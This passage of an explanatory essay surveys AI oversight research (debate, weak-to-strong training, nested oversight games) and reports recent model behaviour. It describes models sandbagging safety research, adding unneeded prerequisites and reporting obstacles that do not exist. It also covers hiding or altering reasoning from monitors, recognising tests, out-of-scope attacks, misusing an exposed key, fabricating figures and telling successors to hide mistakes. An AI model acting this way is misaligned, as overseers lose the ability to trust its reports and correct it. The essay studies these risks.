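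A dishonest debater may still have an easier task than an honest one. Beth Barnes and Christiano described the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020. A dishonest debater builds an argument from many plausible steps, at least one of which is false, and neither side can find an error, even if the honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong.

For example, a computer can quickly establish that a 600-digit number isn't prime without finding any of its factors. Suppose the dishonest debater claims the number is prime, divides the possible factors into a million ranges, and asserts separately that each one contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one assertion is false, but searching even one range would take far too long. If she has to name a false one to win, she will almost certainly lose. The overseer can't solve this by rejecting every argument in which the opponent finds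 no flaw, because true claims with long proofs would then lose too.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a debate between a prover and an estimator. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims. The estimator gives each one a probability of being true, without having to pick out a false one. The prover then chooses one of the smaller claims and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim until it reaches something the judge can decide.

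In the example, the estimator could assign each range a 99.9999% chance of containing no factor. These estimates are consistent with one of the million ranges containing a factor, so the estimator can still deny that the number is prime. To win, the prover would have to identify where the estimates are wrong, but it can't locate the factor either, so lying no longer gives it an advantage.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that an honest debater can then win using about as much computation as its opponent, but only with a stable argument. An argument is stable if small errors about its parts cause only a small error about the whole. The argument about ranges is unstable, because changing each estimate by one in a million can reverse the conclusion. An honest prover therefore couldn't use it either, even if the number were prime, though mathematicians have much shorter proofs for primes.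 It is not known whether every truth that matters about, say, a hospital reform has a stable argument, and the guarantee doesn't cover any that lack one.

Experiments on debate have given encouraging but limited results. In a study by Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), two models that had read a story argued about a question on it in front of a judge who hadn't. Debate raised the accuracy of model judges from 48% to 76%, and of human judges from 60% to 88%. But the judges only lacked access to the story, and could have answered the questions by reading it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of tasks. Debate did better than a judge answering alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but results were mixed on the other tasks. Overseeing a superintelligence is more like those other tasks, because giving the overseer all the documents wouldn't enable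 her to understand them.

### The judge's own mistakes

Debate and similar methods assume that people with help judge better than people without it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation Bias*, telling participants that the model was usually but not always right. None of the simple forms of help they tried had an overall advantage, but showing people arguments for both answers made them more accurate when the model was wrong. In a second study, participants researched the questions online and became more confident in the model's answers, even the incorrect ones.

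Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed earlier experiments with more hopeful results. They found people in those experiments had probably done well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

They recommend comparing any method of oversight with simply believing the model, which is a surprisingly hard test to pass. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and an overseer catches half of its mistakes. She improves on the model only if she wrongly rejects fewer than 5.6% of its correct answers. If the model is right 99% of the time, she can wrongly reject no more than about 0.5% of them. An overseer whose judgment hasn't changed can therefore go from useful to harmful because the model got better. This calculation counts all mistakes equally, though. If one undetected mistake could be catastrophic, it may be worth rejecting many good answers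 to catch it.

AI systems have also become very persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This seems a bigger problem for an overseer who listens to a single AI adviser than for one who judges a debate, where the opponent is just as persuasive. Persuasiveness still matters in a debate if some falsehoods are easier to defend than the truths that refute them. If the overseer is biased towards familiar or flattering conclusions, some falsehoods would have that advantage, and training would teach the AIs to argue for them.

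### Learning from a teacher who is often wrong

Another approach is to train the stronger system on the overseer's labels, mistakes included, in the hope that it won't learn the mistakes. A language model may already have learned to tell true answers from false ones in its first stage of training, in which case the labels might only have to show it which of its abilities to use. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation.

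Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), then at OpenAI, had no superhuman model to experiment on, so they let a small model play the part of the human. They trained it on correct answers, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. They then measured how much of the difference between the two models the training had recovered:

recovered share = (result − weak model) / (strong model's best − weak model)

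The strong model's best is its score after training on correct answers. Suppose the weak model scores 60%, the strong model's best is 90%, and the strong model scores 75% after training on the weak model's labels. It has then gained 15 points of the 30-point gap, so the recovered share is half.

That is roughly what happened when a model at the level of GPT-2 (2019) supervised GPT-4 (2023) on language tasks. Rewarding GPT-4 for trusting its own confident answers over its teacher's raised the share to almost 80%. The method did much worse at predicting which of two replies people would prefer, the task closest to what developers need when training a model to do what people want.

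Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain how a student can surpass its teacher. They prove for a simplified case that

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between them

where each term is an average squared difference. If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the trained student still differs from its teacher by 0.08, then the student's error is at most 0.12. The simplified case assumes that the student can represent the right answers. The improvement comes from labels the student *couldn't* reproduce, because the teacher's mistakes didn't fit any pattern available to it. A student able to copy its teacher exactly has a disagreement of zero, and the formula then promises no improvement.

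This result is worrying for anyone who wants to apply the method to superintelligence. A more capable model can fit more patterns, including the patterns in human mistakes, and a model that has read most of what people have written is well placed to learn those. If an overseer approves of whatever sounds convincing, then how convincing an answer sounds will predict her scores better than whether it is true. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that human errors might be easier for future models to imitate than a small network's errors were for the models they tested.

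*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train a model without labels from humans or another model. The method searches for the set of labels that the model finds most coherent, then trains the model on them. On three tasks, including judging whether an answer is truthful, it matched training on correct labels and did better than training on labels from crowdworkers. It fails when the model has no reason to find the desired distinction natural. For example, it couldn't discover an arbitrary preference, invented by the researchers, for poems that mention the sun. So a model may well have a concept of truth that overseers can bring out and use, but the method might not discover what a particular group of overseers wants.

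Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied strong models with two objectives that could conflict, such as being helpful and being harmless. They found that a strong model could appear aligned in areas its weaker supervisor knew about but behave differently in areas the supervisor didn't, and that this could get worse as the capability gap widened. Inserting a model of intermediate ability between the two helped somewhat.

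### A chain of overseers

People might be able to oversee a superintelligence through a long enough series of intermediate models. They would align a system slightly more capable than themselves, that system would supervise a slightly more capable one, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight and have tried to calculate how often it would work.

In games between an overseeing Guard and an evasive Houdini, the researchers gave each model a rating in each role, based on its results against every opponent. They compared both ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. They assume that once a model is capable enough to play a game at all, its rating in that game rises in a straight line with its general rating until it reaches the game's ceiling. The slope of that line matters most. With a slope of 0.5,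 100 extra points of general rating add 50 points in the game.

| Game | The Guard's task | What greater general ability does | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one killer among six players | Helps detection more than deception | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Helps judges, but not debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | Helps Houdinis more than Guards | 10.0% |
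| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping from a fictional company | Helps Guards, but hardly helps Houdinis | 9.4% |

On these estimates, oversight by debate was barely better than chance at a gap of 400 points. Its figure is much higher than those for the other games, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, while a player who acted at random in the other games would almost never win.

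The details of the other games make the results harder to interpret. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini had to alter a program so that it passed its usual tests but failed on one chosen input. Stronger Houdinis won more often only because more of their faults worked. They were no better at getting a working fault past the Guard. In Wargames, the two sides submitted plans to a third model, which narrated five imaginary months and then decided whether the AI had escaped. The Houdini therefore only had to describe an escape, which is very different from carrying one out. The narrating model also reused details, such as a scientist called Dr Anya Sharma, who appeared in 12% of the transcripts.

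The success rates in the table already allow for the best number of intermediate steps. Shorter steps are safer individually, but every step has to succeed. If the steps are independent, the probability that the whole chain holds is

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed together about 60% of the time. To reach 99% overall, each step would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

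Suppose a game favours the Guard by 400 points when both players have equal general ability, each point of general ability is worth one point in the game, and the overseer has to bridge a general ability gap of 400 points. With one step, the advantage and the gap cancel out, so the Guard wins half the time. With two steps, the gap is only 200 points each time, which leaves the Guard 200 points ahead. She wins each step 76% of the time and both steps 58% of the time. The chance of winning every step falls to 56% with three steps and 31% with ten. Extra steps soon do more harm than good because the Guard would win each step only 91% of the time even against an equal.

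If the game favours the Houdini instead, Engels and colleagues find that dividing the gap doesn't seem to help. Developers can therefore gain more by finding a kind of oversight that favours the overseer than by adding overseers to the chain.

Risk also accumulates across generations of systems, as it does across years in Yampolskiy's argument. If each generation carries a 5% risk of permanently losing control, the chance of still having control falls to half after about 13 or 14 generations. For comparison, the American goal for nuclear reactors is fewer than one damaged core in 10,000 years of operation.

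These calculations are more useful for showing what the chain depends on than for predicting whether it would hold. The researchers told the models to act as adversaries, so a 10% success rate for the overseer means that a hostile system would usually win. It doesn't measure how often systems will be hostile. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and Engels and colleagues measured single steps rather than whole chains. Real steps might not be independent. If the same flaw in a method would spoil either every link or none, a chain of ten links that each hold 95% of the time could also hold as often as 95% of the time. But the flaw, if present, would pass from each overseer to the next, and nobody in the chain could notice it.

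### The case that it can be done

*Research on Superalignment Should Advance Now* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2025) argues that aligning a superintelligence is achievable. It proposes that developers alternate between making a system more competent and making it conform better to human values, so that its competence never gets far ahead of its conformity. Several of the results above can support this view.

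The games leave out most of an overseer's advantages. A developer can run a model on the same problem a thousand times, read its internal activity, and change its weights after a bad answer, none of which a chess player can do to her opponent. She can mix questions she knows the answers to with questions she doesn't. She decides how large the next step in capability will be, and can wait if the last one went badly. She doesn't have to judge every answer correctly either, because the weak-to-strong experiments suggest that a model can learn the intended lesson from a teacher who makes mistakes. The Riemann proof shows that the gap in ability hardly matters where people can specify exactly what they want, as in mathematics and some software. And the chain of oversight only has to hold until it reaches systems that are better than people at alignment research.

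This case is good enough to make "impossible" look too strong. Its weakest point is that researchers know how well these methods work only because they also know the right answers. Burns and colleagues could calculate that GPT-4 had recovered almost 80% of the difference because they had the correct labels. Nobody will have such labels for a superintelligence. Developers would have to test a method on questions they can check and assume that it works equally well on those they can't, but a system that could tell the two apart could treat them differently.

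Christiano co-invented debate and was among those who found its most serious flaw. In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, he defended the hope that began this line of research, arguing that good research is usually much easier to recognise than to produce. Even so, in April 2023 he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, and the probability that humanity will have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. The larger figure includes failures that even perfectly aligned systems might not prevent.

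## Is alignment keeping up with capability in today's models?

Nobody has yet had to oversee a superintelligence, but developers have trained several generations of models, each more capable than the last, and tested how they behave. Whether alignment is keeping up depends partly on what we count. A new model could misbehave less often than its predecessor and still be more dangerous, because it does more damage when it misbehaves or is harder to catch. A rough formula puts these things together:

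expected harm = *n* × *r* × (1 − *d*) × *h*

Here *n* is the number of tasks people give the model, *r* is the share of tasks in which it does something its overseers wouldn't want, *d* is the share of those actions that overseers catch in time, and *h* is the average harm done by one they miss.

Suppose a model misbehaves in ten of 10,000 tasks, and its overseers catch nine. Its successor misbehaves in only five, but its reasoning is harder to read, and the overseers catch three. The number of uncaught bad actions has doubled from one to two. If people trust the successor with twice as many tasks, that number rises to four, and each action may do more harm because the successor is more capable. So as models become more capable and do more tasks, the rate of bad actions has to fall just to keep the harm constant. It has to fall faster if monitorability declines, meaning that overseers are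 less able to tell from a model's reasoning and actions what it is doing and why.

No developer has published all four numbers for any model. Capability is easier to track because researchers have several common scales for it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four scales, driven by models that write out their reasoning before answering.

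### Better behaviour, or better at spotting tests?

Some of the best evidence that training can reduce misbehaviour comes from a study that OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI systems, published in September 2025. They looked for covert actions, which OpenAI defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task, and found them in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They then trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. Across 26 tests unlike those in its training, the model's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. Apollo said the training could "significantly reduce, but not eliminate" such behaviour (quoted in Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment*).

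The study also reported a rise in evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In one experimental run, it went from 2% to 20.6%. A model may behave well because it recognises a test, in which case its good results won't carry over to ordinary use.

Suppose a model never misbehaves in a test it recognises and misbehaves in 1% of all other cases. As recognition rises from 2% to 20.6% of tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 0.98% to 0.79%, even though the model's behaviour outside tests has not changed. A rise of that size is far too small to explain a thirtyfold drop in covert actions. But researchers usually count awareness only when a model mentions it in its reasoning, and a model may often recognise a test without mentioning it.

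Models also seem to be getting better at recognising alignment tests. Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026), in *Measuring alignment eval tells*, had AI agents investigate 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because an environment looks fake or a task looks like a planted opportunity to misbehave (a honeypot). This isn't quite the same as telling a test from real work, but it means that a model could know when its behaviour is being examined, so a low rate of misbehaviour in such tests is weaker evidence than it was in 2025.

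### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and, according to Transformer, called it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives figures that allow a comparison with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More serious misalignment flags, in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks | Baseline | About half as many | OpenAI |
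| Altered its written reasoning when told to | 16.1% | 60.9% | OpenAI |
| Completed a simulated attack on targets outside its task | 6.3% | 29.2% | UK AI Security Institute |

Astra did better on the first measure and worse on the other two. The second is how often a model can alter its chain of thought on request. The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and overseers read it for signs of trouble. OpenAI doesn't want a model to be good at altering it, because the model could then leave out whatever overseers need to see. The figures are for reasoning of a page or two, and the earlier GPT-5.5 succeeded in only 1.7% of cases. Astra sometimes wrote substantially less reasoning when OpenAI told it that somebody was monitoring what it wrote. Some of its successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning, only commands to its tools.

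These findings largely show that the model can hide things, not that it does so without being told to. OpenAI points out that they come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI has also seen no evidence of Astra concealing one line of reasoning inside ordinary text about something else, so it thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

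That limit is less reassuring when the tasks are harder. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in TNW (2026), wrote that Astra seems able to solve hard competition maths problems "entirely in its head". Press reports attributed this to recurrent depth, a design that lets a model repeat its internal computation before it writes anything. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". According to Fortune (2026), he also said he expects monitoring may become harder even without such design changes, though OpenAI can do things to strengthen it. If he is right, developers can't solve the problem just by avoiding recurrent depth.

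The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, produced the third row of the table. It gave models hacking tasks with a limited scope, in a simulation where no real system was within reach, and watched whether they attacked anyone else. In some runs Astra invented identities, talked to simulated developers and tried to slip malicious code into open-source projects. Its reasoning often acknowledged the limits of the task before it went beyond them. When researchers told it that anything not listed was out of scope, it did so much less. (OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.)

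The rate of completed attacks depends on both willingness and skill. A model no more willing than its predecessor but better at hacking would also complete more attacks, so we can't conclude that Astra is four or five times as inclined to attack outsiders. The increase harms outsiders about as much whichever the cause.

At least two explanations could reconcile this with OpenAI's finding that Astra set off half as many flags. One is that OpenAI's simulation drew on its staff's coding work, which seldom gives a model reason to attack anybody, whereas the institute's tasks were all about attacks. Another is that Astra's behaviour improved less than the flags suggest. A monitor with access to less of the reasoning will raise fewer flags even if nothing else changes. Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". OpenAI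 therefore treats the model's underlying alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional one. That order makes sense, but some of the evidence that the underlying alignment is good comes from the monitors.

OpenAI's next models, released in November, didn't reverse the trend. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes their system card, OpenAI's report on its tests of the models. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested and was better at evading monitors in some tests. It is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

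Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, since he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow. He is right about the direction under the formula above, because expected harm rises with *r* flat, *d* falling, and *n* and *h* rising. The size of the increase is unclear, because monitors that watch a model's actions as well as its reasoning can, for now, catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

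### Whose measurements are these?

Most of the numbers come from companies testing products they want to sell, though these companies have also published plenty of unflattering findings. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes six cases that OpenAI disclosed. One model, answering questions about earnings in a California county, found an exposed access key and used it without permission. It still didn't find the figures, so it made them up. Another had the right answer to a question about lakes but lacked the web citation the task required, so it uploaded its answer to the internet and cited the upload. During its training, GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly left later versions of itself instructions for concealing mistakes or odd behaviour from testers. These cases show what kinds of misbehaviour occur but not how often. OpenAI concluded that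 the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

Anthropic has become more cautious in its overall assessment of its own models. When it released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "very low". By 1 September, it rated the risk "low rather than very low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It kept the rating at low for Opus 5.5 later that month and for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the latest rating.

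Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's tests had shown alignment improving again with Opus 5, so the new rating doesn't reflect worse scores. Anthropic attributed the rating to its greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The company had become less sure how much to trust the results of alignment tests.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, justifies the rating partly on the grounds that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe misalignment affecting most of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It lists as limitations that covert capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than Anthropic believes. These limitations are serious because part of the evidence that such misalignment hasn't been missed comes from how the models behave when Anthropic assesses them.

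Outsiders have checked some of this. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic warned that many of its findings would not carry over to ChatGPT, which has extra instructions and filters that the tested models lacked. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by the evaluator METR, examines the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

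Outside reviewers don't always agree with the companies. In May METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR considered weak evidence of the overall risk because the sample was small and people are bad at answering such questions accurately. The UK institute's result for Astra is also less favourable than OpenAI's headline figure. There is less independent evidence than evidence from developers, and it is somewhat more worrying, though people who look for problems are likely to find more of them.

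### Having AI align its successors

If models are improving faster than people can work out how to align them, one response is to have the models do some of the alignment work. This resembles nested oversight, except that each generation would supervise the next and also invent new methods for aligning it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI intends to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance "deep learning and alignment".

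In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Alignment Researchers*, reprinted in Fred Talks (2026), on using language models to extend scalable oversight. In a further study in August, Anthropic gave automated researchers ten target failures to work on and reported their results alongside those of 28 human researchers. Anthropic doesn't call this a direct comparison. A fair comparison would give people and machines the same time, tools and information, and it would still cover only failures that somebody had already identified. Finding a fault that nobody has thought to look for is a different skill, and probably a more important one for overseeing more capable systems.

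There are also doubts about the models' judgment. Zvi reported that scores fell on Anthropic's test of research taste. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2 in biology, quoted in "Fable and Mythos 5.2", found that the model was highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data but tended to overestimate the novelty of minor variations on existing work. A researcher with that weakness could produce many papers without making much progress.

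### Less work on safety

On 4 November 2026, OpenAI's alignment researchers reported that GPT-6 Astra did less work when it believed it was helping with safety research. Mowshowitz quotes their report at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. The researchers first noticed Astra adding unnecessary prerequisites, abandoning solutions that worked, and reporting obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. One project, meant to evaluate sabotage by models, stalled for days until the researcher switched to a different model.

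IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* reports that OpenAI tested the suspicion with pairs of programming tasks. The two versions of each task had technically identical code and differed only in the names, comments and documentation, which presented the work either as safety research or as research on making AI more capable. OpenAI scored the results against a checklist that the model couldn't see. Astra completed about 10% of the items under the safety description and 16% under the capability description, while GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference.

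Open refusals account for only a little of this, as OpenAI found by excluding more and more of the sessions:

| Sessions included | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All | 6 |
| Without explicit refusals | 5 |
| Also without stated decisions to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without any expression of ethical doubt | 0.75 |

So the underperformance is correlated with ethical doubt, even when the model expresses the doubt only briefly and never says it will do less. This doesn't prove that the doubt is the cause, because the tasks that prompt it might also differ from the rest in some other way that explains why removing them shrinks the gap.

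OpenAI also examined how its employees used Astra in Codex, its programming tool. In 0.25% of requests about safety and alignment, the model's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user, compared with 0.11% of requests about capabilities. OpenAI thinks the 0.25% figure may be a lower bound, since most of the gap in the experiment appeared without any such decision being stated in the reasoning.

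An overseer would struggle to notice this in a single project. Distinguishing a 10% completion rate from a 16% rate at the usual statistical standards takes roughly 500 checklist items under each description, even if the items are independent. She would also need a matched task with a different description, which real projects don't come with. OpenAI's misalignment monitors did not flag most of the suspicious sessions. Its researchers started investigating because they knew from experience how fast such work should go, which an overseer of a much more capable system wouldn't know.

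The dispute is mainly about Astra's motive. Nate Soares of MIRI took the finding as a sign that developers have no idea what is going on inside the model. Marcus Williams of OpenAI suggested that Astra finds these tasks dubious but doesn't want to refuse openly. Much safety research looks bad out of context, since it involves training models to evade monitors or writing attacks to test defences. When OpenAI added an instruction to be careful, the gap grew by half, which fits Williams's explanation better than a plot against alignment. OpenAI searched a large body of Astra's reasoning and found no evidence that it was hiding its abilities, trying to influence decisions about its release, or strategically obstructing safety research, but could not rule out motives that the model never wrote down.

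Neel Nanda, who studies how models work internally, replied that an aligned Astra would tell the user that it didn't want to help. That seems correct, because an overseer can give the task to somebody else after an open refusal but may conclude from quietly inferior work that a good method has failed. Astra wasn't trying to do what its overseers wanted, so its behavior was misaligned whatever its motive.

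The cause remains uncertain. IT之家 reports that the gap was close to zero at the start of reinforcement learning and grew to six points during it. OpenAI found that one automatic judge, in certain tests, scored covertly reduced help above either an open refusal or a completed task. Rewarding that behavior could have strengthened it, but OpenAI couldn't establish that this judge was responsible. Removing the effect of one set of training examples from the finished model closed the gap, though other experiments did not confirm that those examples alone had produced it. As with emergent misalignment, behavior trained for one kind of request may have spread to another.

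Mowshowitz quotes a MIRI employee known as Keltan, whose earlier complaint offers some independent support. Keltan said in September that Astra seemed to put subtle mistakes into work for MIRI but not into work for a youth arts charity, while Claude was eager to help with the MIRI work. This is one person's impression, and Keltan admits to disliking OpenAI, but the complaint predates the report.

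### Capable enough to help and safe enough to trust?

People disagreed about the plan long before Astra. Sceptics argue that any AI capable of solving alignment could also escape its overseers, or design a successor that could. The research would require it to think at length about what AI systems want and where their goals come from, so it would be well placed to notice that its own goals differed slightly from its developers'. A model might be able to solve the problem before it was able to rebel, but the sceptics expect this range of ability to be narrow, if it exists, and think that developers chasing capability would pass it without stopping. They also consider the plan circular, because anybody who knew how to give a powerful AI the right goals wouldn't need its help.

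Defenders of the plan reply that it asks for much less than this. The model's values can be imperfect, and it need only be slightly more capable than the top human experts, as long as it doesn't scheme against its developers and makes a real effort on work that is hard to check. Building one such system could be far easier than aligning a superintelligence directly, and people could put an enormous amount of labour into it. Weaker models could also help, under restrictions, even if nobody trusted them. This largely answers the charge of circularity, since what people would have to achieve unaided is easier than what they want the AI to achieve.

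It is unclear whether the easier goal is within reach, and the answer depends a lot on what kind of research remains. If alignment needs thousands of experiments with clear results, untrusted models can run them and people can check a sample. If it needs a few deep ideas, somebody has to recognise the right idea among many convincing wrong ones, a task human judges have performed poorly on. Sceptics also doubt that a partly aligned model is much safer than a misaligned one once it becomes very capable, while defenders think partial progress reduces the risk.

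Astra poses a problem for both sides. The sceptics' argument starts from a model that understands that its goals differ from its developers' and acts on the difference. As far as OpenAI can tell, Astra was not scheming, yet it still failed at the one kind of work on which the plan depends. The defenders' standard includes real effort on tasks that are hard to check, and Astra fell short of it even though it is less capable than the AI either side has in mind. However, people noticed the failure, and a different model did the work. GPT-5.6 Sol also had no such gap, so a capable model need not have this fault. Developers could routinely give the same safety task to models with different training and compare the results, though this would not reveal faults that all the models share.

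### How much time is there?

The plan also has to work before the systems it is meant for arrive. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to data on training, scores of unreleased models, and staff. Its report of 5 November, as described in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the factor was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

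METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that about 80% of the acceleration comes from using AI in the research. People are still in charge of the work, and staff told METR that AI mostly assists them. However, The Indian Express quotes METR as seeing "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

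The main estimate has weaknesses too. The index measures tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The public also can't see most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that an account of what drives the speedup would show others how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

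Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where its AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to monitor everything in its own AI development. In August, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, they apparently have. Four days after the report appeared, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 without declaring the threshold crossed, and Mowshowitz objected strongly.

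The published figures don't settle the matter. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, then on a simple reading it multiplies Anthropic's progress by about 1.7, short of the threshold of 2. The same calculation gives about 1.2 to 2.6 over METR's full range. METR's estimate also reflects an unreleased model newer than Fable 5.2, though Mowshowitz considers the two reasonably close in ability. An overseer who wants to act before AI reaches the threshold has little reason to wait for a more precise number.

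The report changed some people's expectations considerably. *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, whose 2023 estimates covered much longer periods, as now seeing a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's main scenario has an intelligence explosion in 2027. Mowshowitz takes that possibility seriously but thinks people have changed their expectations too much, and he advises being prepared for things to look mostly normal in 2029. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but said it isn't confident about this.

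At 1.9 times the old pace, progress that used to take a year takes a little over six months, or between four and nine months across METR's range. Alignment research would have to speed up by the same factor to keep up. AI can speed it up too, but perhaps not by as much. Suppose AI doubles the pace of capability research by adding an extra year of progress every year, but adds 40% less than that to alignment research, matching the relative shortfall in OpenAI's test. Capability would then advance by two years in every calendar year and alignment by 1.6. After three years, alignment research would be 1.2 years behind, and a developer who wanted to let it catch up would have to pause capability research. This is only an illustration, since completed checklist items are a poor measure of research progress and the acceleration figure comes from a different company.

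## Does natural selection favour careless developers and selfish AI?

A developer who pauses to let alignment research catch up may lose ground to one who doesn't. If this keeps happening, careless developers and the systems they build will make up a growing share of the industry, even if hardly anybody prefers them. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that this would be natural selection in the full sense of the term, and that it would favour AIs that spread at our expense. His argument goes roughly as follows:

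1. Natural selection occurs whenever individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others.
2. AI development meets these conditions.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits, which help an individual spread at the expense of others.
4. Even if some developers build altruistic AIs, others will build less altruistic ones, which will outcompete them.
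5. The most influential AIs will therefore tend to be selfish.

The conditions in the first step come from the biologist Richard Lewontin and apply to more than living things. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. They had different features, each version resembled the last, and users gradually abandoned Internet Explorer for faster and more secure rivals. The second step, that AI also meets these conditions, is hard to dispute. AI models vary, partly because firms want them for different jobs. Developers build new models with code, data and methods from old ones, and they imitate whichever models succeed.

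The third step relies on examples from nature. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because a lioness without young cubs is readier to mate. A lion that cared for every cub would leave fewer descendants. Hendrycks expects something similar among AI agents that work for businesses, even if the agents, like lions, have no desire to spread. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has every option that a law-abiding agent has, plus some illegal ones. It may seldom use them, but it will do better whenever it can profit from breaking the law and escape punishment. Likewise, an AI that is hard to switch off will tend to outlast one that people can switch off easily.

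Hendrycks thinks competition has already made AI less safe. Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect, whereas AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, was stronger but much harder to understand. Developers gave up transparency for performance in that case, but it was a single change of method. They have since found ways to make learned systems behave better, such as the training that reduced covert actions in OpenAI's o3.

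"Selfish" also has an unusual meaning in this argument. It refers to the spread of information, not to anyone's motives. An AI that takes over a person's job often counts as selfish, whatever it is trying to do. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a later restatement by Hendrycks and others, also counts an AI as selfish if it helps people develop more intelligent but less interpretable AIs. A system that does exactly what its owner wants could be selfish in this sense. The argument could therefore be correct without showing that future AIs will be misaligned, although people might still lose influence to them.

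### Would AIs cooperate with people?

Evolution produced both humans and lions, but humans cooperate far more. Hendrycks reviews the usual explanations of cooperation and finds that most wouldn't protect us from AI.

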